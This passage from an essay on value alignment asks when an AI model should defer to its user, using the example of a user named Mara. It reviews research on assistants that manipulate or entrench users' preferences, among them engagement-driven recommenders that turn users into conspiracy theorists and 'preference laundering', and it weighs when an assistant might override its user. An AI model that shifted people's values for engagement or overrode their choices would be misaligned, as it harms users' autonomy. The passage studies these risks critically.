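The assistant cannot observe *q*, because nobody has an independent record of what Mara's evenings are worth. The value of deferring rises linearly with *q*, so uncertainty about *q* does not by itself favour deferring. If *q* is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.75, the assistant should use the average, 0.85, and so act. But that average could be too low. If the assistant counted every disagreement with its own estimate as Mara's mistake, it would judge her unreliable whenever the estimate was wrong.

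The assistant's idea of the true value may also be worse than hers. It learned its 0.9 from her evenings, so its estimate includes any mistakes in her judgment then. Suppose actions like this one are good only 70 per cent of the time, and she is right 80 per cent of the time. Acting is then worth 0.4 and deferring 0.5, but an assistant that trusts its 0.9 will act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. Training the assistant on other people's judgments would bring in their mistakes instead, and its developers would still have to choose between rival standards for what counts as a mistaken judgment.

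Besides acting or simply deferring, the assistant could tell Mara something useful and then let her decide. If she is right 80 per cent of the time unaided and 95 per cent after hearing it, informing her and then deferring is worth 0.85, compared with 0.8 for acting and 0.7 for deferring without informing her. On the evaluative account, the information can include reasons to think prestige is worth less than she supposes. This account therefore gives the assistant more ways to raise *q*, as well as more reasons to doubt it.

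Even if *q* were known to be low, Mara's authority over her own life need not depend on her accuracy. Her sister might be better than she is at predicting which evenings Mara will be glad of, but this would not entitle the sister to answer Mara's invitations for her. One could add a penalty for overriding Mara to the calculation. If the penalty were 0.2, acting would be worth 0.6, and deferring would be better once *q* exceeded 0.7. But someone who thinks Mara has a right to decide would object that a large enough benefit could then outweigh the penalty. Humeans and evaluative theorists can both believe in such a right, because their dispute is about why people act. The toddler's case is different partly because nobody thinks a toddler has authority over the route to preschool.

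### Assistants that change what people want

The calculation with *q* also assumes that the assistant does not change Mara's reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's cognitive state includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, each state has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can change her state.

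In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He does not want to see them, but if he did he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first showing is worth −100 by his original reward function, and each later one is worth +100 by his new one. A system that scores each moment by Bob's reward function at that moment comes out ahead by the third showing, so its best policy over any longer period is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement implicitly have this objective. They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

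| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Her last one, applied to everything before it | Allows any influence she ends up approving of |
| Initial reward | Her first one, applied to everything after it | Can lock in early wants |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
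| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | Her present one, looking one step ahead | Still permits influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Requires a normative choice |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have; each must rate the result at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

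A system built on Humean lines risks serving or entrenching a want that its owner would reject, as the initial-reward objective can. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his reward function. The chatbot may go on encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Mara's assistant could do something similar by declining invitations that might have changed her mind. Retraining it would not necessarily help, because by then she might sincerely ask it to keep declining them. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) summarises a related warning from Edelman and colleagues that systems aligned to values without justifications may adopt norms that arose from manipulation or addiction. A Humean can object to such a system too, since Mara may also want to keep her friends, though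 her evenings do not reveal it.

Of the eight objectives, privileged reward is closest to pursuing R\*. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with it if the chosen reward function leads to good behaviour, but they think choosing one is difficult in complex settings. The corresponding danger for an evaluative system is that it will present manipulation as correction, since its developers could call any change towards their chosen reward function an improvement. Nobody could refute them from the mathematics alone, because Carroll and colleagues show that the structure of Bob's case also fits stories in which the influence seems desirable. Mara's evenings could change in the same way whether her assistant talked her out of prestige with a good argument or did so because its developer earns a commission on restaurant bookings. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated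 Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system appears to serve a user's wishes but shapes them towards its own ends.

Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective in the table, ParetoUD, to avoid having to decide which influence is legitimate. The early and later Mara rank the two kinds of evening in opposite orders, so any change in the proportion of each kind would be worse than inaction according to one of their reward functions. The assistant could still help her finish the same work faster, if both the early and later Mara approved. *Constructive Alignment* objects that in practice this objective would often recommend doing nothing.

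### Evidence of influence, and proposed limits

Two experiments suggest that even short conversations with chatbots can influence people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots shifted people's moral judgments in a chosen direction, and the shift persisted for 14 days. The paper also warns that users might not be aware of the influence. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), the chatbots had no persuasive aim and did not name any values. Even so, a conversation of at most ten minutes moved participants' reported priorities towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than a non-interactive AI control. This effect had receded by the next task.

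Both results are a problem for assistance games, although neither shows whether people judged better or worse afterwards, since that would require a standard for the judgments. If the way the assistant asks a question affects Mara's answer, her answer is weaker evidence about her reward than the model assumes. Even a temporary effect could matter if she decides while it lasts.

Constructive Alignment proposes to limit such influence. It compares how a person's preferences would develop with the system and under a baseline, and caps the difference both in total and at each step. These caps would restrict sudden insight as much as sudden manipulation if both moved Mara's preferences equally far. The paper acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A separate rule requires that the system not be expected to increase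 the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This rule does not cover moral disagreement, so it would not distinguish a good argument about what is worth having from a bad one that relied on no false facts.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines the opposite danger, that assistants will hold people to their old preferences. In its model, anchoring assistants more strongly to past preferences lowered the population's utility, and the paper suggests that updating faster could partly prevent lock-in. But an assistant that updated quickly would also adopt any changes in people's preferences that it had caused.

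### Could evolved values be unreliable?

Any mistake Mara made was her own, but Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that would cast doubt on many or all human values at once. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped people's values by favouring whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce, without tracking what is really good. Some of these arguments target particular values, such as egoism or the desire for retribution, while others target all of morality.

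If such an argument works, an assistant that inferred human values perfectly could still pursue the wrong things. Dale and Saad add that a capable system might change its values when it encountered these arguments, even if IRL had given it the values its designers intended. They think assistance games face much the same difficulty.

Dale and Saad stress that the arguments are extremely controversial. One objection is that similar reasoning would also undermine many other beliefs. Another is that a third factor explains both why evolution favoured a value and why the value is correct. If survival is generally good, for example, evolution could have led people to value some of the right things without tracking goodness itself. Sharon Street instead concludes that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, so a different evolutionary history would have produced different moral facts. Dale and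 Saad answer that the belief that morality depends on attitudes may itself have a suspect evolutionary origin. They also point out that people reflecting with full information might reject some of their values on learning where those values came from.

These arguments are strongest against evaluative theorists who think that value does not depend on anyone's attitudes. A Humean can say that a basic desire never needed to track anything. But Dale and Saad argue that serving people's preferences would not avoid the issue, because people may want the origins of their values taken into account. Someone who used evolution to discredit Mara's desire for prestige would also have to explain why it did not discredit her desire for company. A general argument of this kind would not give her assistant a reason to overrule her, because it would lower confidence both in her verdicts and in the estimate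 the assistant learned from human behaviour.

Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments, and that people remain able to correct the systems. They argue that responding well to such an argument would not make a dangerous system safe, but responding badly could make a safe one dangerous. They propose giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. It would mostly err by doing nothing, which they think people could usually put right later, though not in settings such as motorway driving.
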